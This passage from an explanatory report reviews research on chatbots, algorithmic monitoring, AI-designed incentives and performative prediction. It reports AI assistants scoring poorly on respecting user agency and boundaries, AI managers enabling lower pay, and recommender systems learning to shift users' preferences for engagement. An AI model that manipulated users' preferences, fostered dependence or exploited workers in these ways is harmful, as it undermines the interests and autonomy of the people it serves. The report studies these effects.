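Results over several weeks are less encouraging. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, published by the research network CESifo. People felt better about the conversations but lonelier. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a two-week trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had 296 new university students talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write a short journal entry. Talking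 to another student reduced loneliness more than talking to the chatbot.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no overall effect of the chatbot on people's social lives, but people who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had more influence on their relationships with family and friends.

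A companion chatbot could relieve a person's loneliness each evening while making them more dependent on it. When researchers randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks, the heaviest users ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The same problem affects a study of people who use Replika, a companion app. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, their Reddit posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. Many of the 18 users interviewed had turned to a companion when they were lonely or after a bereavement or break-up, and described gradually coming to rely on it.

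A user's dependence on a chatbot gives its operator power even if the chatbot never argues for anything. A user who would miss the chatbot has a reason to accept a higher price or give up more personal data to keep it.

### Testing support for users' control

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future through action. It covers six behaviours, with 500 invented user messages for each. A grading model starts each response at ten points and deducts some for listed faults. The table shows average scores for 25 models.

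| Behaviour | What a good response does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information missing from the request | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects the user's unusual priorities | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
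| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become, say, the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Some newer models scored lower than older ones. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored around 90% on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored 12 to 24%. Companies have since replaced the models tested, so the scores are weak evidence about today's assistants.

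Some of the scores also depend on debatable judgements. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation. Users in that test put an odd preference, such as a fondness for palindromes, ahead of ordinary benefits such as money. An assistant lost points for steering them towards the money, which many people would call sensible advice.

Using models as graders made it affordable to mark tens of thousands of responses, but a grader may favour some models over others. OpenAI's o3 did the main grading and was also one of the models under test, while GPT-4.1, another test subject, wrote the messages. Three other models regraded 20 of the assistants and ranked them in nearly the same order as o3 had, so favouritism by o3 probably didn't decide the results.

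The researchers also had 468 people grade 900 of the responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while an individual person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. o3 was therefore closer to the average human score than a typical person was, but people agreed only weakly with each other. Agreement between models doesn't prove accuracy either, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

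The benchmark's largest gap is that it doesn't measure effects over time, because each test consists of one message and one reply. In *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) argue that the risks of such systems build up through continued use, so checks at fixed moments can miss them. For example, an assistant might get full marks for refusing to be a user's boyfriend, yet become the only one the user confides in after two months of nightly chats.

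## Rewards and penalties set by AI

A worker can ignore an agent's arguments for Sunday shifts without losing anything, unless the operator adds a bonus for people who take the shifts or a deduction for people who skip them. Economists worked out how people ought to respond to such rewards and penalties decades before AI agents could impose them.

### The expected penalty

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against its likely cost. In the simplest version of the model, that cost is the chance of getting caught (p) times the size of the fine (f):

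expected penalty = p × f

A $500 fine with a 2% chance of detection has an expected cost of $10. An $11 fine with a 90% chance of detection has an expected cost of $9.90, which is almost the same. A driver who would save $8 by parking illegally should therefore look for a legal space under either system, and a driver who would save $15 should park illegally under either.

Becker wanted to find the cheapest way for a society to limit crime. In the notation of Amherst College's *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment*, the aim is to choose p and f so as to minimise the sum of three costs:

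D(O) + C(O, p) + b × p × f × O

O is the number of offences, D(O) is the harm they do, and C(O, p) is the cost of catching offenders. The last term is the cost of punishing them. For fines, b is close to zero, because a fine only transfers money. Catching more offenders takes more police or supervisors, whereas a larger fine costs almost nothing extra to impose. In the model, large fines and few inspections therefore work better when detection is expensive.

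Monitoring by software costs about one five-hundredth as much as paying people to listen and look, so an operator can afford a high chance of detection and a small fine. The smaller fine benefits the people being monitored, because someone the system wrongly accuses loses $11 instead of $500.

But the operator does not have to cut the fine. If it keeps the $500 fine and raises the chance of detection from 2% to 90%, the expected penalty rises from $10 to $450, which is 45 times as much, even though the written rule is the same. Workplace rules can become harsher in the same way. A rule that gives workers a warning after three late arrivals in 30 days is mild if a busy supervisor notices only the worst cases, but it becomes strict if a door sensor logs every arrival that is even a minute late.

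### Why certainty deters more than severity

The frequent $11 fine probably deters people better than the rare $500 fine, although according to the formula they should work about equally well. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a research review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does.

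One reason is that people learn from what happens to them. Suppose someone breaks a rule once a week for 50 weeks. With a 2% chance of detection each time, they have a 36% chance of never getting caught, and if that happens they may well decide that nobody enforces the rule. With a 90% chance, they will pay about 45 small fines and will probably understand the system after the first or second. Those fines total about $495, close to the average of $500 with the 2% chance.

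The speed of a penalty also matters. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, cite a review by Pratt and Turanovic, according to which the deterrent value of a swift punishment tends to decay with any delay, even one of minutes or seconds. Courts take months to impose a penalty, but an agent that detects a breach could deduct the fine within minutes.

In theory, a cautious person should fear a 2% chance of losing $500 more than a near-certain loss of $11, for the same reason that people buy insurance. Becker inferred that if certainty deters offenders more than severity, offenders must like taking risks. A simpler explanation may be that many people treat a 2% chance as zero. In either case, deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught, so a hidden camera deters nobody until the first penalties arrive.

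### How false positives weaken deterrence

A penalty gives people a reason to comply only if complying makes it less likely. If q is the chance that the system penalises someone who kept the rule, the real incentive is:

(p − q) × f

A more sensitive system can weaken the incentive to comply, which depends on the gap between the share of offenders who are flagged and the share of compliant people who are. Suppose an operator lowers its threshold so that it catches 90% of offenders instead of 80%, but also wrongly flags 15% of those who comply instead of 2%. The gap narrows from 78 to 75 percentage points. With an $11 fine, the incentive to comply falls from $8.58 to $8.25, although the operator will report catching more offenders.

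False flags weaken the incentive to follow the rules more when a penalty can happen only once. If three flags lead to dismissal, a worker whose accent triggers a false flag every day will lose her job however she behaves, so the threat gives her no reason to comply. Robodebt had a similar defect, because people with uneven earnings could receive a debt notice even if they had reported their income honestly.

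Unfair treatment may also make penalties less of a deterrent. Grolleau and colleagues cite research by Yasrebi-De Kom and colleagues (2022) in which harsher sanctions deterred further misconduct only among people who felt the process had been at least neutral.

People also seem to care whether the punisher gains from punishing. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes a 12-round game with 668 players, in which some players decided how to treat others and a third party could take money from them. Punishers earned a bonus for taking money in four rounds but not in another four. Players cooperated less when punishment was profitable, perhaps because they could no longer take a penalty as a sign that they had done wrong. The Dutch fraud team that had to recover its own costs also stood to gain from punishing, as does an employer that keeps whatever its agent deducts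 from wages.

### Monitoring in cars, hospitals and restaurants

Three large field studies tested what people do when a device or program reports on them and someone else can act on the report. None of these systems was an AI agent, but all made detection cheap and nearly certain.

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a major American car insurer that offered customers possible discounts on later premiums if they let it track their driving for a short time. Their data covered more than a million customers. The drivers who accepted were already safer than the rest, so comparing them with other customers would have exaggerated the effect of tracking. They therefore compared the same drivers' claims during and after tracking, using untracked customers to account for other changes over time. They estimated that drivers were 30% safer while the insurer was tracking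 them.

Drivers largely stopped taking extra care once the tracking ended and good driving could no longer earn a discount. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme still greatly increased the insurer's profit, partly because the insurer had learned which customers were safe, and that it produced large gains in overall welfare. Many drivers were reluctant to join, and the insurer had to offer large discounts to persuade them. The 30% figure therefore comes from volunteers with money at stake, and drivers forced to accept tracking might respond differently.

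Hospital staff typically wash their hands less than half the times the rules require it. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, using a radio-tag system that recorded whether each person washed. The system captured more than 20 million occasions for hand-washing, according to Infection Control Today.

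Compliance rose sharply at first and then slowly declined. RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* reports that the largest rise was 180% and that the decline began after about two and a half years. Staats and colleagues found that in several units that stopped monitoring individuals during the study, compliance fell below its pre-monitoring level. At one hospital, compliance dropped 75.6% from its peak. If a hospital that started at 30% had seen both the largest rise and this drop, its compliance would have peaked at 84% and ended at about 20%.

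Staff may have come to wash their hands because a sensor was recording them, and stopped when it was removed. But the units that dropped the monitoring were not chosen at random and may have had other problems, so the evidence for the initial rise is stronger than the evidence for the fall below the starting point. The slow decline under continuing monitoring also matters for AI agents. The researchers concluded that monitoring needs sustained commitment from managers, and Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* warns managers not to "monitor and forget". An agent would not lose interest in the records as a manager might, but staff could still get used to its reminders.

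The restaurant study concerns theft by staff. A server can, for example, charge two tables for the same drink by moving it from a paid bill to another table's bill, and keep the extra money. Software can search sales records for such patterns. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) uses theft and sales data from 392 restaurants, belonging to five firms, that adopted such software on different dates. It compares changes at restaurants that had just adopted the software with changes over the same period at restaurants that had not.

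*IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that theft fell and revenue rose by about 7% after restaurants adopted monitoring software. Most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour, rather than from firms replacing dishonest staff. Revenue rose by much more than the value of the theft that the software could identify, probably because servers who could no longer steal put more effort into selling, which also increased their tips. The comparison assumes that adoption dates were unrelated to other changes at each restaurant. It covers only the introduction of the software, so it can't show what would happen if a firm switched it off.

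In all three cases the system recorded something fairly definite, such as a person's driving, a hand-wash or a line on a bill. An agent that docked pay for an impatient tone of voice would make many more mistakes, and its penalties would deter less for the reasons above.

### Incentives designed by AI

People wrote the rules in all three field studies. In a series of experiments, researchers at Google DeepMind instead let an AI system work out how to treat the players of a game. First, people play the game, and the researchers train neural networks to imitate them. The AI system then learns by trial and error which policies score best with these simulated players. Finally, new groups of people play under the policy it has learned.

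Raphael Koster and colleagues used this method in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Four players received unequal numbers of coins and chose how many to put into a shared fund, which then grew. A redistribution rule determined how much each player got back. The researchers compared three rules that people had designed. In a simplified example with two players, the richer one has 10 coins and contributes 5, the poorer one has 2 and contributes both, and the fund grows from 7 coins to 11.2.

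| Rule | How it divides the fund | Richer player gets | Poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Libertarian | By the number of coins each contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins each contributed | 3.7 | 7.5 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, contributions fell as the rounds went on, because a player who kept everything still got an equal share of what the others put in.

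The AI designer could see each player's starting coins and contributions, and its goal was to win votes. People played under its rule and a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to use in a further game. The AI's rule partly made up for the initial inequality, returned little to people who held back their coins, and won a majority against the human-designed rules. Votes are a better target than an operator's profit because the players decide what counts as success. But a majority can still approve a rule that treats the outvoted player badly, and few employers would let staff vote on the system that sets their pay.

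The second experiment posed a harder problem because players could exhaust the resource. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) gave the AI a common pool to divide among the players in each round. Players could keep what they received or return it with interest, which replenished the pool. The researchers compared the AI with two simple policies, one that gave to everybody regardless of behaviour and one that gave in proportion to what each player had returned.

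The AI left players with a larger surplus than either policy did. It was more generous when the pool was full, and it temporarily gave less to people who had kept their share. A temporary penalty lets a player who has kept everything start contributing again. A strictly proportional rule can shut that player out, because someone who receives nothing has nothing to return. The researchers studied what the AI did and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain. It performed about as well, and players liked it better. This suggests that operators could use AI to search for a good rule and then publish a plain version, instead of relying on an opaque system.

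The third system changed only who dealt with whom, and gave out no money. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which each player could pay to benefit all of their neighbours in a network or keep the money. Between rounds, an AI "social planner" recommended making or breaking particular links to raise cooperation, based on the network and players' past choices. By the end, 77.7% of choices under the planner were cooperative, compared with 42.8% in networks whose links never changed.

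Earlier strategies cut uncooperative players off from the others. The planner instead learned to place them in small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods, where they tended to start contributing. Both this AI and the one that shared out the pool learned to treat offenders fairly leniently, though nobody had told them to.

An operator may not need machine learning to get such results. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis added simple bots that rearranged links using only local information. Among 1,024 players in 64 networks, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when the bots intervened in people's choice of partners. The two experiments differ too much to compare the bots directly with the planner, but a short hand-written program clearly produced a large gain.

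### From games to workplaces

These experiments used real people and real money, but they leave out most of what makes managing people difficult. The AI had exact data on every contribution, so it never punished anyone by mistake. The game's designers had also defined cooperation in advance, whereas an employer has to decide whether a nurse who skips a form to sit with a frightened patient is cooperating. Players risked small sums for a short time among strangers, and they had no equivalent of complaining to a union or looking for another job.

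The study also provides less evidence than the number of participants suggests. The planner's 208 participants formed 13 groups, and players within a group influence each other, so the result rests on 13 outcomes under the planner and 11 in the fixed networks. Real organisations are also larger, with resources passing through overlapping groups. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) examines that situation, but only with simulated players.

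Small changes to a game can reverse the effect of punishment. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of a contribution game across 360 versions with about 7,100 people. Depending on the version, letting players punish each other raised the group's welfare by up to 43% or reduced it by up to 44%. Whether players could communicate mattered most, followed by features such as whether contributing was opt-in or opt-out and how long the game lasted. A penalty's success in one online game is therefore weak evidence that it will work in a warehouse, and an operator would need to run a trial there. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, likewise finds that AI has no consistent effect on cooperation, and points to incentives, group structure and institutions as the deciding factors.

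### How people respond to an AI's decisions

The deterrence formula leaves out who imposes the penalty, which might matter to subjects. They seem willing to obey an AI's rules even without a penalty. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed each of 977 Americans 20 coins worth 10 cents apiece. One coin disappeared every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep the rest. A rule told them to wait until a sign changed, and waiting cost them $1.20. Breaking the rule carried no penalty and hurt nobody. When told that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% of participants followed it, compared with 63.9% when told that another participant had.

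Penalties from an AI may also seem at least as effective as those from a judge. Grolleau and colleagues asked 209 people how much a sentence would deter others from offending. People rated two hours of community service for leaving dog waste as a stronger deterrent when an AI imposed it than when a judge did. For a year in prison for starting a fire, the ratings did not differ significantly. The participants were acquaintances of students, and those who read about an AI were older and more often women than those who read about a judge, so this is weak evidence even about opinions, let alone actual deterrence.

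People appear to resent an unfavourable decision less when it comes from an AI. Chao and Choi (2026) ran six experiments in which more than 2,500 people imagined a workplace dispute with a bonus or promotion at stake. Those who lost the dispute thought the decision fairer if an AI had made it, and were more willing to accept it. The difference disappeared when the researchers reminded people that algorithms often copy human biases. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* found no general preference for AI or human judges in two experiments on the narrower question of whether an employee was right to refuse to help a selfish colleague.

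In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) paid 382 people to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft in each of three ten-minute rounds, while a manager watched. After each round, the manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned a real bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents. One AI manager used human-written rules about how quickly a worker should progress. Another, a decision-tree model, was trained on online workers' ratings of videos of the game.

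| Manager | Rated advanced | Average pay per round | Effect on motivation compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 29 cents | |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 31% | 26 cents | No clear change |
| Rule-based AI | 1% | 18 cents | No clear change |
| Decision-tree AI | 1% | 11 cents | Lower |

The workers' self-ratings would have earned them about 28 cents a round, close to what human managers paid. Under a human manager, workers rated lower than they had rated themselves felt unfairly treated. Under the rule-based AI this reaction was weaker, and workers stayed motivated on about 40% less pay. Dong and colleagues call this "silent exploitation", because resentment normally limits how far an employer can cut pay. The harsher AI manager, however, did reduce both motivation and the sense of fairness.

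The 40% cut under the rule-based AI came to only about 33 cents of the average worker's $8.67, or 4% of total earnings, because everyone also received $7.80 for taking part. Workers saw only one manager each and could not talk to each other, so they could not know that a human would have paid more. Staff in a real company can compare payslips, and would notice if a new system cut their wages by 40%.

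Automated rewards can also reduce effort without seeming unfair. In an experiment reported in *The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025), a manager either decided on a bonus after seeing a worker's performance or set a threshold in advance for an algorithm to apply. Workers chose lower performance under the algorithm, though they rated the two procedures as equally fair and trustworthy. They expected different thresholds under the two procedures, which may explain the difference in performance. The automated bonus also had a fixed standard that nobody could reconsider after seeing the work, so the experiment did not test automation alone. An agent built on a language model could judge the work afterwards, as a manager does, so it might avoid this loss of effort.

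Dismissal is the heaviest penalty that most employers can impose. Strobel describes a laboratory experiment by Corgnet (2023) in which either a person or an algorithm chose which of two workers to dismiss. Workers tended to react less negatively when the algorithm chose. Those who were kept on generally performed better when a person had chosen them, but for most tasks the difference was not statistically significant.

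## How people and systems adapt to each other

An employee who works under a scoring system for months will learn what it records and what it misses. The operator then adjusts the system using records of behaviour that this learning has already changed. Most of the experiments on penalties were too short to show what happens as both sides keep adapting.

### When one task counts and another doesn't

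In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical relationships tended to break down once a central bank used them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, describes a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Effort on one task makes the others more tiring or leaves less time for them, so a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest.

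Suppose a call-centre worker can put effort into answering calls quickly (e₁), which the software counts, and into solving callers' problems properly (e₂), which it doesn't. She chooses the amounts that make this sum as large as possible:

(6 + b)e₁ + 6e₂ − ½(e₁² + e₂²) − ½e₁e₂

She gets satisfaction worth $6 from each unit of either kind of work, and b is the bonus for a unit of fast work. The squared terms make each extra unit more tiring than the last, and the final term makes each kind of work more tiring the more she does of the other. A unit of fast work is worth $10 to the company and a unit of careful work $30.

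| Bonus per unit of fast work | Fast work | Careful work | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 units | 4 units | $160 |
| $3 | 8 units | 2 units | $140 |
| $6 | 12 units | 0 units | $120 |

With a $6 bonus, the software counts three times as much work as before, but her work is worth a quarter less and the company also owes her $72. Bonuses can still benefit the company in this model. If careful work were worth only $5 a unit, the $3 bonus would leave the company $6 better off after paying it.

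Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure important tasks may do best to pay a flat wage, or to put the measurable and unmeasurable tasks into separate jobs. A language model could measure more of a call-centre worker's job by rating whether each caller's problem was solved. But the worker would then have a reason to do whatever earns a good rating, such as getting the caller to say thank you, even if the problem remains.

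Scientific American describes a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed the daily limit on driving hours but more likely to crash. They may have crashed more because they drove faster to cover the same route in less time.

### When control costs goodwill

The worker in this example gets the same satisfaction from good work whatever the company does. According to the theory of motivation crowding, outside rewards and controls can reduce that satisfaction. VoxEU's *How financial incentives affect performance* explains that an enjoyable task can turn into something people do for the money, so they do less of it if the pay is low.

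In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld ran a game in which a worker had 120 points and could give up any number of them. The employer gained two points for each one given up, and could either require a small minimum or leave the worker free to choose. Workers gave an average of 17.5 points when the employer required at least 10, and 23 when the employer left them free.

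FORRT's public atlas of replications lists one replication of *The Hidden Costs of Control*, with a mixed outcome. Across four repetitions with 476 people, control again made some workers less generous, but usually not enough to cancel out what the employer gained by setting a minimum.

Threatening to withhold pay can reduce workers' output, especially on difficult work. In one field experiment, 693 online workers copied details from photographs for a flat payment. Some then learned that they would lose their pay if they marked more than 8 of the next 20 photographs as unreadable. Their output fell by 5.5% relative to workers without the limit, and by 20.5% on the hardest third of the photographs. The workers who had put in the most time beforehand reacted most strongly. The limit was deliberately easy to evade by typing in false details, so the experiment measured the loss of goodwill without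 the usual benefits of control.

Workers may react differently to control when software imposes it instead of a human employer. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, had 244 people position sliders on a screen for pay, each paired with another participant who acted as the employer. In some rounds, workers earned nothing unless they reached a minimum. The minimum raised performance when the employer had chosen to impose it, but not when an algorithm had. However, control by a human employer made workers less likely to trust that employer with any of their money in a later game. An operator who hands control to software may therefore avoid some resentment but also lose the extra effort.

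### The day-care fines

The best-known evidence that a penalty can backfire comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups there for 20 weeks. From week 5, six randomly chosen centres fined parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late. These centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

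| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Centres with the fine | Centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness among parents doubled after the introduction of a small penalty, and it stayed high. This counts against the theory that small penalties deter people if they are certain to be applied, because parents knew the staff would notice every late arrival.

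A popular explanation is that the fine turned a favour into a service with a price, so parents no longer felt guilty. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what parents learned. The contract had never mentioned lateness, so a parent who was often late risked an unknown consequence, perhaps even losing the child's place. The $2.70 fine gave parents reason to believe that nothing worse would happen, and cancelling it did not make them worry again. Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge that a very large fine would probably have reduced lateness.

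The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data from the first day-care study. Econlib quotes him complaining that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini then repeated the experiment in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) and arranged for Rubinstein to call the managers. Lateness rose again, most among families that had often been late before the fine, and it rose further after the fine ended.

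Both field studies come from the same two researchers, and a later test by others did not support their findings. When people in online surveys read about a similar day-care centre, they said a fine would make them late less often, but only while it was in place. However, people may not know how they would respond to a small fine, or may not want to admit it.

Studies of other incentives also conflict. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) reports eight laboratory experiments in which incentive contracts could reduce voluntary cooperation even after the incentives ended. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* pools experiments with 2,894 users of natural resources such as farmland, and finds that payments increased conservation and did not reduce it afterwards.

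Forcing people to change their behaviour may provoke more resistance than paying them to. *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) reports a survey of 3,306 Germans in which enforced limits on carbon-heavy lifestyles drew strong negative responses, even from people who would have adopted greener habits voluntarily.

Financial incentives may also help or harm less than these disputes suggest. Irsova's meta-analysis found that the average effect of incentives on performance in field experiments was zero or tiny after correction for publication bias. An operator therefore can't assume that a small bonus or fine will improve behaviour, and the risk of making it worse is greatest where people were already making an effort for other reasons.

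### Electronic monitoring on average

Some employers monitor their staff without adding a bonus or fine. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 groups of people in studies of electronic monitoring at work.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
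| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as rule-breaking | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between people. The link with rule-breaking may also arise because employers have more reason to monitor a workplace where people already break the rules.

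Monitoring was more strongly linked to stress when the system gave workers feedback (0.27) than when it didn't (−0.02, indistinguishable from zero). An AI agent that comments on people's work all day might therefore be more stressful than a camera that gives them no feedback. But half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, so they are a weak guide to agents that can explain a score or take an excuse into account.

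The correlation between monitoring and performance varies widely around its average. Siegel and colleagues' estimates imply that the true correlation is between about −0.2 and 0.2 in most settings. They also left out studies of hand-washing in hospitals, because it is a single, well-defined behaviour, unlike most jobs. This helps explain why their result differs from the field studies in which monitoring worked, since most of those tracked something specific.

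Ravid, White and colleagues found in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* that workers viewed monitoring more positively when it was more transparent and less invasive. Their research covered more than 23,000 people and found no link between monitoring and performance, according to Scientific American. Daniel Ravid told the magazine that this was partly because some employees find workarounds, such as tapping a keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch.

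The reason an employer gives for monitoring workers, or for stopping, can matter as much as the software. Scientific American describes a 2024 study of freelancers on Upwork, an online job marketplace. When top performers were allowed to turn off their monitoring software without explanation, their productivity fell by nearly 20%. It did not fall among those told they had earned this freedom through their impressive output.

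### Chilling effects after surveillance disclosures

The main evidence that monitoring has a chilling effect on lawful behaviour comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how extensively the agency monitored the internet.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the method, after the 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance. Reading these articles was legal, and some of the lost readers were presumably students or people trying to follow the news.

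Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar but smaller effect in Google searches. They had people rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get them into trouble, then compared search volumes in 11 countries before and after the disclosures. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

Both studies depend on a single event that reached everyone at about the same time, so they had no unaffected users for comparison. Other news also drives interest in terrorism. The Boston Marathon bombing, for example, was in April 2013, so some of the later fall in Wikipedia traffic could have been a return to normal. Comparing risky topics with harmless ones helps, but only if interest in both would otherwise have changed in the same way. The studies also measured the effect of learning about surveillance that already existed, and can't show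 what would have happened if it had remained secret.

An experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) avoids some of these problems. She reminded some participants that the government monitors online activity, then asked whether they would comment on a post about American air strikes. Among people who considered the surveillance justified, those who thought most others disagreed with them became less willing to speak. But participants only reported what they would do, and they did so minutes after the reminder. Sören Preibusch tracked people's use of privacy tools after Snowden's disclosures and found little lasting change. The evidence for a short-term chilling effect is therefore much better than the evidence for a permanent one.

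Chilling effects also distort the records a system learns from. If workers stop complaining in a monitored chat, an agent that measures morale by counting complaints will report that morale has improved.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A performative prediction influences the outcome it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this made reliable economic forecasting impossible, because people would act on any forecast with enough authority, according to the review *Performative Prediction* (2023). Some predictions help make themselves true. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Zillow, a property website whose price estimates affect what homes sell for. Others turn out wrong because people act on them, as when a traffic app predicts an empty road and drivers fill it.

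Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the idea its standard mathematical form in 2020. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In their version, the distribution D(θ) depends on the model in use, whose settings are θ. The model's average error once people have reacted to it is called the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is one person's data, ℓ is the error the model makes on it, and E means the average. Each time the operator retrains the model, it picks the settings that would have worked best on the data produced under the previous model:

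θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Retraining has reached a stable point when it no longer changes the model's settings. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches such a point if the error function is suitably well-behaved and a small change in the model changes people's data only a little.

Suppose an agent predicts each salesperson's monthly sales and gives better leads to those with higher predictions. One salesperson's sales are always 20 plus half the agent's prediction. If it predicts 60, she sells 50. It then predicts 50 and she sells 45, and the numbers approach 40, where the prediction is right. If her sales instead rose by 1.2 for each extra predicted sale, a first prediction of 60 would lead to sales of 92, then about 130, and the numbers would keep growing until something else stopped them.

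A prediction can be accurate and still do harm. Suppose an agent predicts which new employees will leave within a year, and the employer trains only those it expects to stay. Some workers would stay if trained and leave if not, so either prediction about them would come true. If the agent predicted that all of these workers would leave, an auditor who checked only accuracy would see nothing wrong. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that accurate prediction is always possible in such situations, however the predictions affect the data, but showed that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

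Sometimes an inaccurate prediction is a success. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict illness partly so that they can prevent it. If a warning leads to treatment and the patient stays healthy, the warning will look like a false alarm in the records.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating performative prediction as another name for Goodhart's law. The salesperson, for example, may never learn that the agent has made a prediction, let alone try to influence it, but the leads she receives still change her sales.

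An operator can have the agent sometimes act at random to find out how much its predictions change outcomes. If the agent always gives weak leads to people predicted to do poorly, the operator can't tell from its records how they would have done with strong ones. The operator could find out by giving strong leads to a few of them, chosen by lottery.

### Learning to change what people want

A system rewarded based on people's reactions can raise its reward by getting better at giving people what they want or by changing what they want. It can change what they want even if the operator never intended it.

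In an invented example, a woman using a video app clicks on five cookery videos a day, or 150 over 30 days. If the app shows her angry political videos instead, she clicks on only three a day for the first ten days, but then develops a taste for them and clicks on eight a day for the other 20, making 190 in total. An algorithm that maximises clicks over the month would learn to show her the political videos, while one that maximises only today's clicks would start with cookery.

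*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, proposes estimating how a user's preferences would develop under recommenders that the designer considers safe, then penalising a system for shifting those preferences too far from that path. In simulations, this avoided manipulation while still producing engagement.

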